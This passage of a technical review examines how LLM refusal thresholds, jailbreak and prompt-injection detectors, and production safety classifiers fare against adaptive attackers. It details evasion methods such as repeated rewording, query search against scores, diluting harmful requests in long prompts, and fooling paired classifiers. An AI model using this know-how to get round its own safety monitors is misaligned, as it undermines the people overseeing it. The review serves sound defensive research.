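An attacker who can try every wording needs only one low score, so the relevant rate is

worst-case miss rate = P(minimum of s(x) over A(r) < t)

where the probability is now over requests instead of prompts. Suppose each request has 20 equally common wordings. If the guard misses exactly one wording of every request, the average-case rate is 5% and the worst-case rate is 100%. If it misses all 20 wordings of one request in 20 and none of the others, both rates are 5%. A conformal bound on the average holds equally well for both guards.

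### What 5% means after many tries

Real attackers can't try every wording, but they can try more than one. If each try has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

1 − 0.95^k

which passes 50% on the 14th try. Tries are often not independent, though. A guard that always gives the same prompt the same score will refuse it the hundredth time as well. Requests can also differ in difficulty. The middle row of the table assumes that one request in ten has a 41% chance of getting through on each try and the rest have a 1% chance, which still averages 5%.

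| Relation between tries | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, all requests equally hard | 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% |
| Independent, some requests harder | 5% | 19% | 46% | 67% |
| Same result every time | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found the pattern in the middle row on 159 HarmBench prompts. On each prompt, the attacker's chance of success approached certainty exponentially with the number of tries. For most of the models, the average over prompts rose more slowly, following a power law, because some prompts very rarely succeeded on a single try.

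To keep an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries to 5%, a guard can miss only about 0.05% of harmful prompts. Take the imaginary guard from earlier, with normally distributed scores that average 0 for benign prompts and 3 for harmful ones. A threshold of 1.36 misses 5% of harmful prompts and refuses 9% of benign ones. Reducing the miss rate to 0.05% requires a threshold of −0.28, which refuses 61% of benign prompts. This assumes the attacker guesses at random, and one who learns from each reply would usually need fewer tries.

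### Rescaling adds no obstacle

A strictly increasing correction keeps the ranking of scores, so the wording that scored lowest before the correction still scores lowest after it. Only the position of the threshold matters to the attacker. But rescaling can make a system look more robust by interfering with the attacker's search. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) changed only the temperature of a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, making it so overconfident that its average confidence was 99.98%. Its accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at 89.0%, since changing the temperature doesn't change any verdict. On reviews that attackers had altered, accuracy rose from 18–31%, depending on the attack, to 38–66%.

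The altered reviews that fooled the original classifier would have fooled this classifier too. The attacks failed to find them because every confidence was near 100%, which made it hard to identify the changes that were helping. Raina and colleagues report that most of the gain in robustness disappeared once the attacker rescaled the scores to a sensible range.

The same thing happened with images. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) examined a defence that adjusts each image to raise the classifier's confidence in its prediction. Its designers had reported 79.2% accuracy on attacked images. An attack that used only the predicted labels, with 10,000 queries, reduced this to 66.6%, the same accuracy as the classifier without the defence.

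### Gates, abstention, randomness and hidden scores

A distance gate could limit the attacker to prompts that resemble the calibration data, but only if the system refuses everything beyond the gate. RISA's gate doesn't do this, so an unfamiliar prompt can avoid the probe. Refusing those prompts would prevent this, but the system would also refuse unusual but harmless ones. The attacker could still look for prompts that are familiar enough to pass the gate and score low enough to pass the probe.

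Abstention works in much the same way. Sending doubtful prompts to a reviewer helps against attacks that score near the threshold, as long as the user gets no answer in the meantime. It doesn't help against attacks that the system confidently misclassifies.

Randomness can make a defence weaker against an attacker who can retry. If a randomised classifier gets an input right with probability p, and draws fresh randomness each time, it gets the same input right N times in a row with probability p^N. If the randomness is fixed, the classifier gives the same verdict every time, so the attacker gains nothing by repeating an input. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument and tests a defence that adds noise to copies of an image and takes a majority vote. The version with fresh noise was always less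 robust to repeated attempts than the version with fixed noise.

Fixed randomness isn't always better against other attacks. Lucas and colleagues tested a defence that uses an image generator to remove the attacker's changes. Its accuracy under a standard attack was 88% with fresh noise and 67% with one fixed noise pattern. Rotating through just three patterns brought accuracy back to 88%.

Language models usually sample their words randomly, so the same prompt can get a refusal once and an answer the next time, even if the guard's score doesn't change. RISA may give an attacker an extra sampled response when it wrongly flags a refusal as a mistake.

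Hiding the score removes useful feedback, but the refusals and answers still reveal which side of the threshold each prompt is on. That information was enough for the 10,000-query attack on the image defence. An attacker can also practise on a similar system, or on an exact copy if the guard's weights are public.

### The record from image classification

Researchers have been testing defences against adaptive attackers longer with images than with any other kind of data. An adversarial example is an image altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets it wrong. The usual measure of a defence is the classifier's accuracy when an attacker may alter each image up to a set limit.

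In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten methods for detecting images altered to fool a classifier. One method caught 98.5% of the altered handwritten digits when the attacker didn't know about the detector. When the attacker had full access to it, the attack succeeded every time, with alterations only about 10% larger on average.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found a common reason for such misleading results. Many attacks follow the gradient, which shows how small changes to an image would affect the classifier's output. Seven of the nine defences they studied made the gradient useless without removing the errors it would have led to. They broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two defences trained the classifier on attacked images, and one kept 47% accuracy under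 attack. Training changes the weights, so neither would count as post-hoc calibration.

Researchers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks, but often not well enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen defences they examined, although nearly all of the original papers had included such tests. One defence, a group of classifiers trained to make diverse predictions, had a reported accuracy of 48% under attack. A standard attack with more and larger steps reduced this to 10%, and further attacks reduced it to 0%. Another defence made random choices and misclassified 5% to 10% of unaltered images, so an attacker could succeed by resubmitting the same image.

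A defence that Tramèr and colleagues had expected to resist their attacks kept some of its accuracy, which fell from 30% to 11% in one version and from 55% to 37% in another.

| Study | Defences examined | What remained of their robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 10 detectors | five added none, three added a little, two helped only on simple images |
| Athalye and colleagues | 9 | six kept at most 9% accuracy, one kept 55%, and the two that trained on attacked images kept 47% and 15% |
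| Tramèr and colleagues | 13 | all fell well short of their claims, several to about 0% accuracy |
| Croce and colleagues | 9 | five were no better than the classifier alone, and four kept 3.7% to 33.7% accuracy |

The last study is the closest precedent for correcting refusals after training. Croce and colleagues tested defences that adjust the input or the model each time it makes a prediction. Five of them show the range of results:

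| What the defence adjusts | Reported accuracy | Retested accuracy | Classifier alone | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image, to raise the classifier's confidence | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Image, to satisfy a detector of attacks | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Image, to make verdicts on altered copies agree | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Image, using a model of what normal images look like | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |
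| Activations, to bring them closer to normal ones | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |

The defence in the last row resembles activation steering. Its 34.5% comes from rerunning its designers' own test, which attacked the classifier without accounting for the defence and used weaker attacks than those in the other rows. The defence in the fourth row does improve on an unprotected classifier, but classifiers trained on attacked images did better with no adjustment. In four of the five cases where the classifier was already robust, the defence made it less accurate under attack.

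An attacker can change a pixel by a small amount but can't do the same to a word, and Nasr and colleagues call gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable. But people can write successful attack prompts by hand, whereas they can't easily make attack images that way. Nasr and colleagues also judge that adaptive testing of language-model defences is worse than it was for image defences a decade ago, so a refusal correction that has passed only its designers' tests deserves at least as much suspicion as those image defences did.

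### Detecting an attack is nearly as hard as resisting it

Detecting and rejecting suspicious inputs, without having to classify them correctly, helps less with this problem than a developer might hope, as Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*.

Suppose a detector can either label an input or reject it. It is robust on an input x, up to distance ε, if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels everything within ε of x. From any such detector one can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust up to ε/2. Given an attacked input x̂ within ε/2 of x, the classifier works as follows:

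1. Run the detector on x̂ and use its label if it gives one.
2. If it rejects x̂, search everything within ε/2 of x̂ for an input x′ that it doesn't reject, and use the label of x′.

The search always finds something, because x itself is within range and the detector accepts it. Any x′ it finds satisfies

distance(x, x′) ≤ distance(x, x̂) + distance(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

so the detector must label x′ correctly or reject it. It didn't reject x′, so the label is correct. Tramèr proves a similar result in the other direction, which makes the two tasks equivalent apart from the factor of two and the computing time.

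The proof holds only for distances that satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The search in step 2 may take far too long to run in practice. But the search needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data, more than a lack of computing power, seems to limit robust classifiers. If so, a claim of very robust detection should be as surprising as a claim of very robust classification at half the distance.

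He applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known. One had a claimed accuracy of 75% at a distance of 2.9, while the best known classifier reached 30% at 1.45. Another, which looks for inputs unlike the training data, as RISA's gate does, had a claimed accuracy of 81%, while the best classifier reached 59%. These gaps don't prove the claims false, but most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks.

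The theorem doesn't carry over directly to prompts. The number of changed words is a true distance, but changing one word can turn a question about killing a process into one about killing a person, which changes the correct label. Detection may still be no easier for refusals. Flagging a disguised harmful request and recognising it as harmful both lead to a refusal, so a separate attack detector has to solve much the same problem as the guard.

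### Attackers with limited budgets

This may be too high a standard. Lucas and colleagues assume that queries are cheap and carry no risk, and Nasr and colleagues assume plenty of computing power. A real attacker may have to pay for queries, wait between them or risk losing an account. Someone acting on impulse may give up after a few refusals.

A simple model shows how much the risk of being caught could matter. Suppose each try gets through with probability p, and each refused try gets the attacker banned with probability c. The chance of succeeding before a ban is

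p / (p + (1 − p)·c)

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, an attacker has an 84% chance of succeeding before losing the account when each refusal carries a 1% risk of losing it, and a 34% chance when that risk is 10%. Longer searches are more likely to end in the loss of the account. Even at a risk of 0.1% per refusal, an account would have only about one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 refusals. However, an attacker who can open new accounts can keep trying. At a 10% risk per refusal, using three accounts instead of one raises the chance of success from 34% to 72%.

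Croce and colleagues suggest that slow defences could become useful if they force the attacker to use even more computing power than the defender. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence can provide security this way, but only if attacks require enough computing power.

These limits apply only to searches on the live system. If a guard's weights are public, the attacker can search on a private copy and send the live system only the prompt that works. If the weights are private, the attacker can search on a substitute model, but this is less reliable. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best attacks built on a substitute typically succeed less than half the time. One success may still be enough, because the attacker can share the working prompt with people who would not have found it themselves.

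## How have safety defences fared against adaptive attackers?

Defences for language models have so far fared much like earlier ones for image classifiers. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve language-model defences. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work. Among the automated attacks, the search attack could send up to 800 queries per scenario, and another ran 32 sessions of five attempts on each target. More than 500 people also took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

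| Kind of defence | Defence | Type of attack | Adaptive success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | prompt injection | above 95% |
| | RPO | harmful requests | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | harmful requests | 100% |
| | StruQ | prompt injection | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | prompt injection | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | prompt injection | 90% or more |
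| | PIGuard | prompt injection | 71% |
| Hidden check on the model | MELON | prompt injection | 95% |
| | Data Sentinel | prompt injection | over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |

The tests used different benchmarks and models, so the rows can't be used to rank the defences. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as little as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign let through 2%.

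People did better than the automated search. On the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one person succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69%. Much of that advantage comes from having hundreds of people who could try each scenario. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, one did better than the search, with a 75% success rate, and two did worse.

### Four detectors with a score

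The four separate detectors are the defences most similar to a calibrated refusal score. Three are small fine-tuned classifiers, and the fourth, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary. The search attack was black-box, but the attacker received the detector's confidence score as well as its verdict.

The table shows results for an assistant that uses tools such as email and a calendar. "Fixed" is one standard attack from the benchmark. The median number of queries is calculated only from the scenarios in which the search succeeded.

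| Detector | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed → adaptive | Median queries | Ordinary tasks completed | GPT-5 Mini, fixed → adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 13 | 74% | 0% → 75% |
| Protect AI | 15% → 90% | 30 | 39% | 0% → 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 21 | 72% | 0% → 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 22 | 59% | 0% → 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 46 | 39% | 0% → 49% |

On Gemini, PromptGuard and Model Armor barely helped even against the fixed attack. A static test would have misled a developer most about PIGuard, which stopped every fixed attack but failed against the adaptive attacker in 71% of scenarios. The detectors slowed the attacker, but a median of 46 queries is not much of an obstacle.

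GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack without any detector, so its zeros say nothing about the detectors. Its adaptive results were lower with PIGuard and Model Armor. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would raise them, but they didn't test this. (Protect AI's 81% leaves out some scenarios, so it isn't evidence that the detector made things worse.)

Another team got a similar result, with lower attack success rates. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign did well against static attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time. The static tests used 420 cases, while the adaptive tests used 40 that were selected because the model was vulnerable to them, so some of the increase probably comes from the selection.

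### Would a lower threshold have caught the attacks?

Many of the inputs that got past the detectors contained nothing obviously harmful. Nasr and colleagues argue that the detectors could not flag such inputs without "significantly raising the false positive rate". This implies that the attacks score in the same range as ordinary text, so a new threshold can't separate the two.

The task completion figures give this some support. PIGuard was the hardest detector to beat, but with it the Gemini assistant completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%. PromptGuard barely affected ordinary tasks but stopped very few attacks. However, Nasr and colleagues did not repeat the attacks at other thresholds, so their argument is based mainly on what the successful inputs looked like.

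Rescoring the same inputs at a lower threshold would not show whether that threshold stops an adaptive attacker. A search that stops at its first success may leave scores just below the original threshold. Lowering the threshold slightly would then catch every stored attack, but the attacker could search again. A fair test has to repeat the attack at each threshold and measure false positives each time.

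The closest thing to such a test is *BarrierSteer* (2026), which examines how a steering defence's resistance to adaptive attacks changes with the strength of the steering. Steering made the models more robust, though some attacks still succeeded, and the paper warns that stronger steering may refuse more benign prompts.

### How far the result carries over to refusal thresholds

None of the twelve defences was a recalibrated refusal threshold, and only two were tested on harmful requests. The calibrated methods described earlier haven't had a comparable test. Chang and colleagues tested RISA on fixed prompts, Tehabsim and colleagues excluded adaptive attacks, and the simulated attacker in Conf-Guard used only known strategies. The case against calibrated refusal is therefore an inference from similar systems.

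Part of that inference is very strong. Rescaling scores doesn't change their ranking, so PromptGuard with Platt scaling would still have PromptGuard's weaknesses. It's also hard to see why a low attack success rate on fixed prompts should be stronger evidence for a calibrated threshold than it was for PIGuard.

The rates carry over less well. Whether an instruction to delete a file is an attack depends on who wrote it, and a detector that sees only the text may be unable to tell. A harmful request still has to ask for something harmful, so its text gives a guard more evidence.

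One experiment in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* fits this view. Leong let an attacker rephrase 30 harmful prompts up to 20 times each, using a DeBERTa safety classifier's score as feedback, and only one prompt got through. But 20 tries is a low limit. Against all four detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested on Gemini, the median successful attack took more than 20 queries, so the same limit would have missed at least half of the successes. In the two tests that did use harmful requests, on RPO and Circuit Breakers, the attacks succeeded almost every time, although neither defence is a detector.

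### Thresholds set for 5% false positives

In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a much more direct test on four published detectors that read a model's internal signals. They used 200 benign prompts to set each detector's threshold for a 5% false-positive rate, then gave the attacker white-box access to both the model and the detector.

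The table gives results for Llama 2 7B. The last column is for OR-Bench prompts, which are harmless but sound alarming. MTK is the paper's own detector.

| Detector | Standard attack caught | Adaptive attack caught | Ordinary benign flagged | Alarming but harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 5% | 6% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 4% | 3% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 5% | 32% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 4% | 9% |
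| MTK | 95% | 76% | 5% | 2% |

On a second model, Vicuna 7B, the four published detectors caught none of the adaptive attacks. Their false-positive rates on ordinary prompts stayed between 3% and 9% across the two models, so an operator who monitored only benign traffic would have concluded that the thresholds were working.

The paper concludes that for these detectors, "No threshold shift fixes both sides at once." That describes HSF well, which missed 72% of the adaptive attacks and flagged 32% of the alarming but harmless prompts. It describes HiddenDetect and SaP less well, because they rarely flagged such prompts. SelfDefend over-flagged the most, with its false-positive rate rising from 4% to 55%, but the paper doesn't test it against an adaptive attack. The paper also reports no AUROC under adaptive attack, so it doesn't show directly how other thresholds would have performed.

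MTK flags a prompt when the set of reference prompts it resembles changes unusually across the model's layers. The attacker got a harmful reply without being detected 17% of the time on Llama 2 and 13% on Vicuna, compared with averages of 60% and 88% for the other four detectors. That is a big improvement, but only MTK's designers have tested it. Its score has no usable gradient, so they had to attack an approximation of it. Defences against altered images often looked strong because they too lacked usable gradients, until someone found a better attack.

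MTK's 2% on alarming prompts may overstate its advantage, because a quarter of its benign reference prompts came from OR-Bench, the source of the test prompts. Adding OR-Bench prompts to SelfDefend's training data cut its false-positive rate on them from 55% to 26% without reducing detection.

### What more attempts buy

Many operators keep their weights private, so white-box access is a strong assumption. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) tested a much weaker attacker, who could only send prompts and read replies and had ten attempts at each of 300 harmful behaviours.

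They compared two existing defences with a layered one of their own. The self-reminder repeats the model's safety obligations after the user's message, and spotlighting marks the message as data. The layered defence does both and then has the model check its own reply for harm. The table gives attack success on fixed prompts and after ten attempts, followed by the share of safe *XSTest* prompts that the model refused.

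| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B, attack success | Safe refused | Llama-3.1-8B, attack success | Safe refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% → 74.3% | 9.6% | 21.7% → 47.7% | 8.0% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% → 60.3% | 10.8% | 8.0% → 16.3% | 22.8% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% → 56.7% | 12.4% | 7.0% → 31.3% | 13.6% |
| Layered | 9.7% → 45.0% | 19.6% | 4.0% → 11.7% | 25.6% |

On Llama, the self-reminder and spotlighting looked equally good on fixed prompts, but after ten attempts spotlighting let through almost twice as many attacks. A developer could easily have chosen the weaker defence from the fixed-prompt results.

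Most of the attacker's gain on Qwen came from repeated attempts rather than from learning from the replies. Fixed prompts beat the layered defence on 11 of 100 sampled behaviours. Given ten attempts at each behaviour, the attacker succeeded on 48 when it could read the replies and on 41 when it was told only that each attempt had failed. Hiding scores or making refusals vaguer would therefore have helped little here.

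The attempts weren't independent, though. If each had an independent 9.7% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 64% of the time, well above the 45% observed. On Llama, the same calculation gives 34%, but the observed rate was 11.7%. Some requests evidently stay hard however often the attacker tries, which helps defenders when attackers give up after a limited number of attempts.

An earlier version of the layered defence used a classifier to decide which prompts needed protection, so that benign users would be spared the defence's drawbacks. The classifier cleared 116 of the 300 harmful requests, which accounted for 73% of the successful attacks, even with fixed prompts. Bayoumi and colleagues then dropped the classifier and applied the defence to everyone. RISA has the same problem, because it can't correct a harmful answer if the prompt's score is too low.

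*BrowseSafe++* (2026) shows that a detector helps less when attackers get more attempts. Its detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, blocks web pages that contain injected instructions. It caught 94.5% of the original attack pages and flagged 6.9% of clean ones. Against an assistant built on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, attackers with eight attempts succeeded on 60% of tasks with the detector and 79% without it. With 64 attempts, they succeeded on 84% and 94%. Nearly all the successful attacks on the guarded assistant came from pages that the detector had passed.

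A November benchmark by Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tested other people's defences for web agents, which are models that operate a browser for a user. The attacker knew how each defence worked and could make ten attempts, but had no access to its weights. The attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average, but most of the defences had already let through at least 87% of the fixed attacks, so adaptation could add little.

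When attackers adapted to SnapGuard, a detector that inspects screenshots, their success rate rose from 15.9% to 80.6% on one type of agent and from 24.3% to 78.3% on the other. Nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms on the fixed attacks had come from a check on the page's general appearance, which the attacker could change without giving up the attack. Another detector in the benchmark, retrained on the attack pages, stopped all of the fixed attacks but flagged 39% to 77% of harmless pop-ups.

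### Adding a second classifier

An attack that lowers one classifier's score may leave another's high, so an operator can treat disagreement between the two as a warning. Leong tested this with white-box attacks on the DeBERTa classifier. Of 100 attacked prompts, 49 scored below 0.5, so the classifier would have let them through.

The alarm went off when the two scores differed by more than they did on 95% of clean prompts. With Llama Guard 3 as the second classifier, it caught 37 of the 49. With a smaller moderation model it caught 46, and with both it caught 48. Using both also raises the false alarm rate to between 5% and 10% of clean prompts, if each alarm keeps its nominal 5% rate.

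These attackers were not trying to fool the second classifier. In a separate test, Leong gave the attacker the weights of both classifiers, and 11 of 20 prompts ended below both thresholds, though some of the 11 had started below one of them. The attack succeeded on six of the 13 prompts that both classifiers had originally scored as unsafe.

Another attacker took the disagreement alarm into account. In one pair of classifiers, the first classifier still blocked 14 of 20 prompts, but in a second pair it blocked only 3 of 10. Leong could not identify what made the difference, so an operator couldn't know which result to expect.

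The tests with informed attackers used closely related classifiers, saved at different stages of training the same model, so their results can't be compared directly with the 37 of 49. Two unrelated classifiers might be harder to fool together. None of 50 attacks that worked on DeBERTa got past Llama Guard without further changes. This is a reasonable argument for keeping the second classifier private, though nobody in this experiment attacked DeBERTa and Llama Guard together.

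### Results that favour the defence

Several other 2026 papers report defences that held up fairly well. In each case the evidence comes from the defence's own designers, as it does for MTK and the layered defence.

*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) describes a detector that follows refusal-related activity through the model. A white-box attacker who optimised against it evaded it only 15.7% of the time, and the attack success rate was 7%. Many of the prompts that evaded it had lost their harmful meaning. However, the attack used only one setting, which prioritised evasion over getting a harmful reply. In the MTK tests, changing that balance reduced one attack's chance of getting a harmful reply from 75% to zero, so results from a single setting could badly understate what an attacker can do.

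*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) steers the model towards refusal only when a detector flags the prompt. This cut the success rate of an optimised attack from 97.5% to 6.5%. However, the attacker tuned the attack to the model's reply, not to the detector, so the result is closer to a strong static test than an adaptive one.

*Defense-as-Skill* (2026) did test a third defence, a guard for agents that use add-on skills, against attackers who revised their attacks against it over three rounds. The guard still reduced attack success in all six risk categories. The reductions ranged from large (43.3% to 8.3% for privacy) to modest (53.3% to 43.3% for the hardest category).

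*CounterSteer* (2026) is the most useful of these papers for judging post-hoc corrections, because it runs the same adaptive search against several defences. The search beat the paper's own steering method on 13 of 18 prompt-injection targets. It also beat two published defences that leave the model's weights unchanged, one on 17 targets and the other on all 18. Against SecAlign, which retrains the model, it succeeded on at most one target. This suggests that retraining can provide protection that run-time corrections don't, but SecAlign's training had covered the kinds of attack used in the search. When Nasr and colleagues attacked the related MetaSecAlign with their own search, they succeeded 96% of the time.

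## What do deployed safeguards add to a calibrated threshold?

The companies that run the most capable models use thresholds as part of larger systems. They train classifiers on attacks, retrain them when an attack succeeds, and restrict accounts that look risky. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from the companies themselves.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, set out to stop universal jailbreaks, which are strategies that get past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a domain. Their main worry is weapons development, where a non-expert would need many detailed answers. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten necessary steps, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. With a universal jailbreak the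 steps are not independent, because a strategy that works on one question works on nearly all of them.

The classifiers learn from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. The one for chemical weapons allows explanations of school chemistry, for example, and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. Training takes three steps:

1. A language model without safety training writes prompts and replies for each category in the rules.
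2. The developers vary these examples by translating and paraphrasing them, and generate attacks automatically.
3. They fine-tune one classifier on prompts and another on replies, adding a large pool of harmless text to limit over-refusal.

The output classifier rescores the reply after every token, and the system cuts the reply off when the score crosses a threshold. The system can therefore stop a harmful reply to a prompt that looked harmless, which no correction to the prompt's score can do.

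An estimated 183 people spent about 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) attacking Sharma and colleagues' prototype for bounties of up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. But the thresholds were so strict that the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which is too much for deployment.

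A later version, limited to chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It added 23.7% to computing costs and blocked 95% of a large set of automated attacks, compared with 14% without the classifiers. No human team attacked this version, so the thousands of hours of human attacks and the 0.38-point increase come from different systems. With the prototype's broader rules, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic.

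Sharma and colleagues set the later version's thresholds by ordinary calibration. They tried many pairs of input and output thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on false positives. One limit capped added refusals at 0.5 points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot logs. The later version therefore differs from a lightweight correction mostly in its scores, which come from models trained for this job.

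One apparent universal jailbreak of the prototype was due to an implementation error, not the scores. The error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply.

### Reading the reply next to the prompt

Some replies can be recognised as harmful only when read with the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the two separate checks with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt together with the reply as it is generated. This increased the compute the safeguards needed by about 50%, so they then looked for ways to reduce it.

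They found them in a cascade, where a cheap first stage scores everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a second stage. If the stages cost c₁ and c₂ per exchange and the first escalates a fraction f, then

cost per exchange = c₁ + f·c₂

In one version, the first stage used a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. With c₂ = 1, the total is about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe that uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of traffic, so the total is about 0.055, roughly an eighth as much.

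| System | Relative computing cost | Red-team attempts | High-risk breaks | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output checks | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 28% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

Attackers found one high-risk break in the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours, and no universal jailbreak. A break is high-risk if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% more computation.

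These are good results, but the break counts are too small to rank the systems. At the break rate of the separate checks, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 breaks on average, and would produce one or none about 12% of the time. At the two-stage cascade's rate, they would produce one or none about half the time. The questions and bounties also changed between tests.

Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but they measured the older design at 0.073%, so the like-for-like improvement is much smaller.

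The probe needed a change in training to work on unfinished replies. Each training label covers a whole exchange, but the harm may start near the end, and ordinary training would teach the probe to suspect the harmless beginning as well. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's log-odds over 16 tokens to get z̄ₜ and weight the loss ℓₜ at each position by

wₜ = e^(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ e^(z̄/τ)

where τ controls how sharply the weights concentrate. Positions that the probe considers harmless get little weight, so it can score a harmless opening as harmless without a penalty. A confident false alarm gets a lot of weight, which is appropriate because one alarm stops the reply.

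For escalated exchanges, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's log-odds plus 0.45 times the classifier's. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier −3, the result is −0.25, so the classifier's score can outweigh weak evidence of harm from the probe. Combining the scores helps because their errors overlap less than those of two ordinary classifiers.

### Why long prompts broke the Gemini probes

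Google has also put probes into production. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and found that probes trained on short prompts failed on very long ones.

Averaging token scores can hide a harmful request in a long prompt. Suppose the request has 100 tokens that score +10 each, and every other token scores −1. The average is 4.5 in a prompt of 200 tokens but −0.99 in one of 100,000. Taking the highest score instead avoids this dilution, but a long harmless prompt is then more likely than a short one to contain a high score by chance.

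The selected design takes a weighted average within each ten-token window and uses the highest average. This reduces the effect of a single odd token while still letting a brief harmful passage stand out.

They chose each probe's threshold t by minimising a weighted error on validation prompts. These included ordinary harmless prompts and short attacks, so the rule amounts to

minimise (50 × false-positive rate + 5 × miss rate) / 55

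Under this rule, lowering the threshold is worthwhile only if it raises the share of attacks caught by at least one point for every 0.1 points it adds to the false positive rate. The table shows results on prompts unlike those in the validation set. The last column covers attacks that another model rewrote.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long benign flagged | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
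|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 3.0% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The probe in the second row did well on attacks, but it also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts worked about as well as the new design but cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts.

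The last column is the discouraging one, because the selected probe missed 42.5% of the attacks. Kramár and colleagues call these attacks adaptive, but the other model rewrote each one only once, without feedback from the probe. A real adaptive attacker would have more chances. They say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

They also tried a cascade with two thresholds, in which the probe decides the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash judges the 8% or so in between. The cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars are wide. They also write that one of the new probes beats every language model, but in their main results that probe has a weighted error of 2.50%, which is higher than Flash's 2.04%.

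### Retraining after a failure

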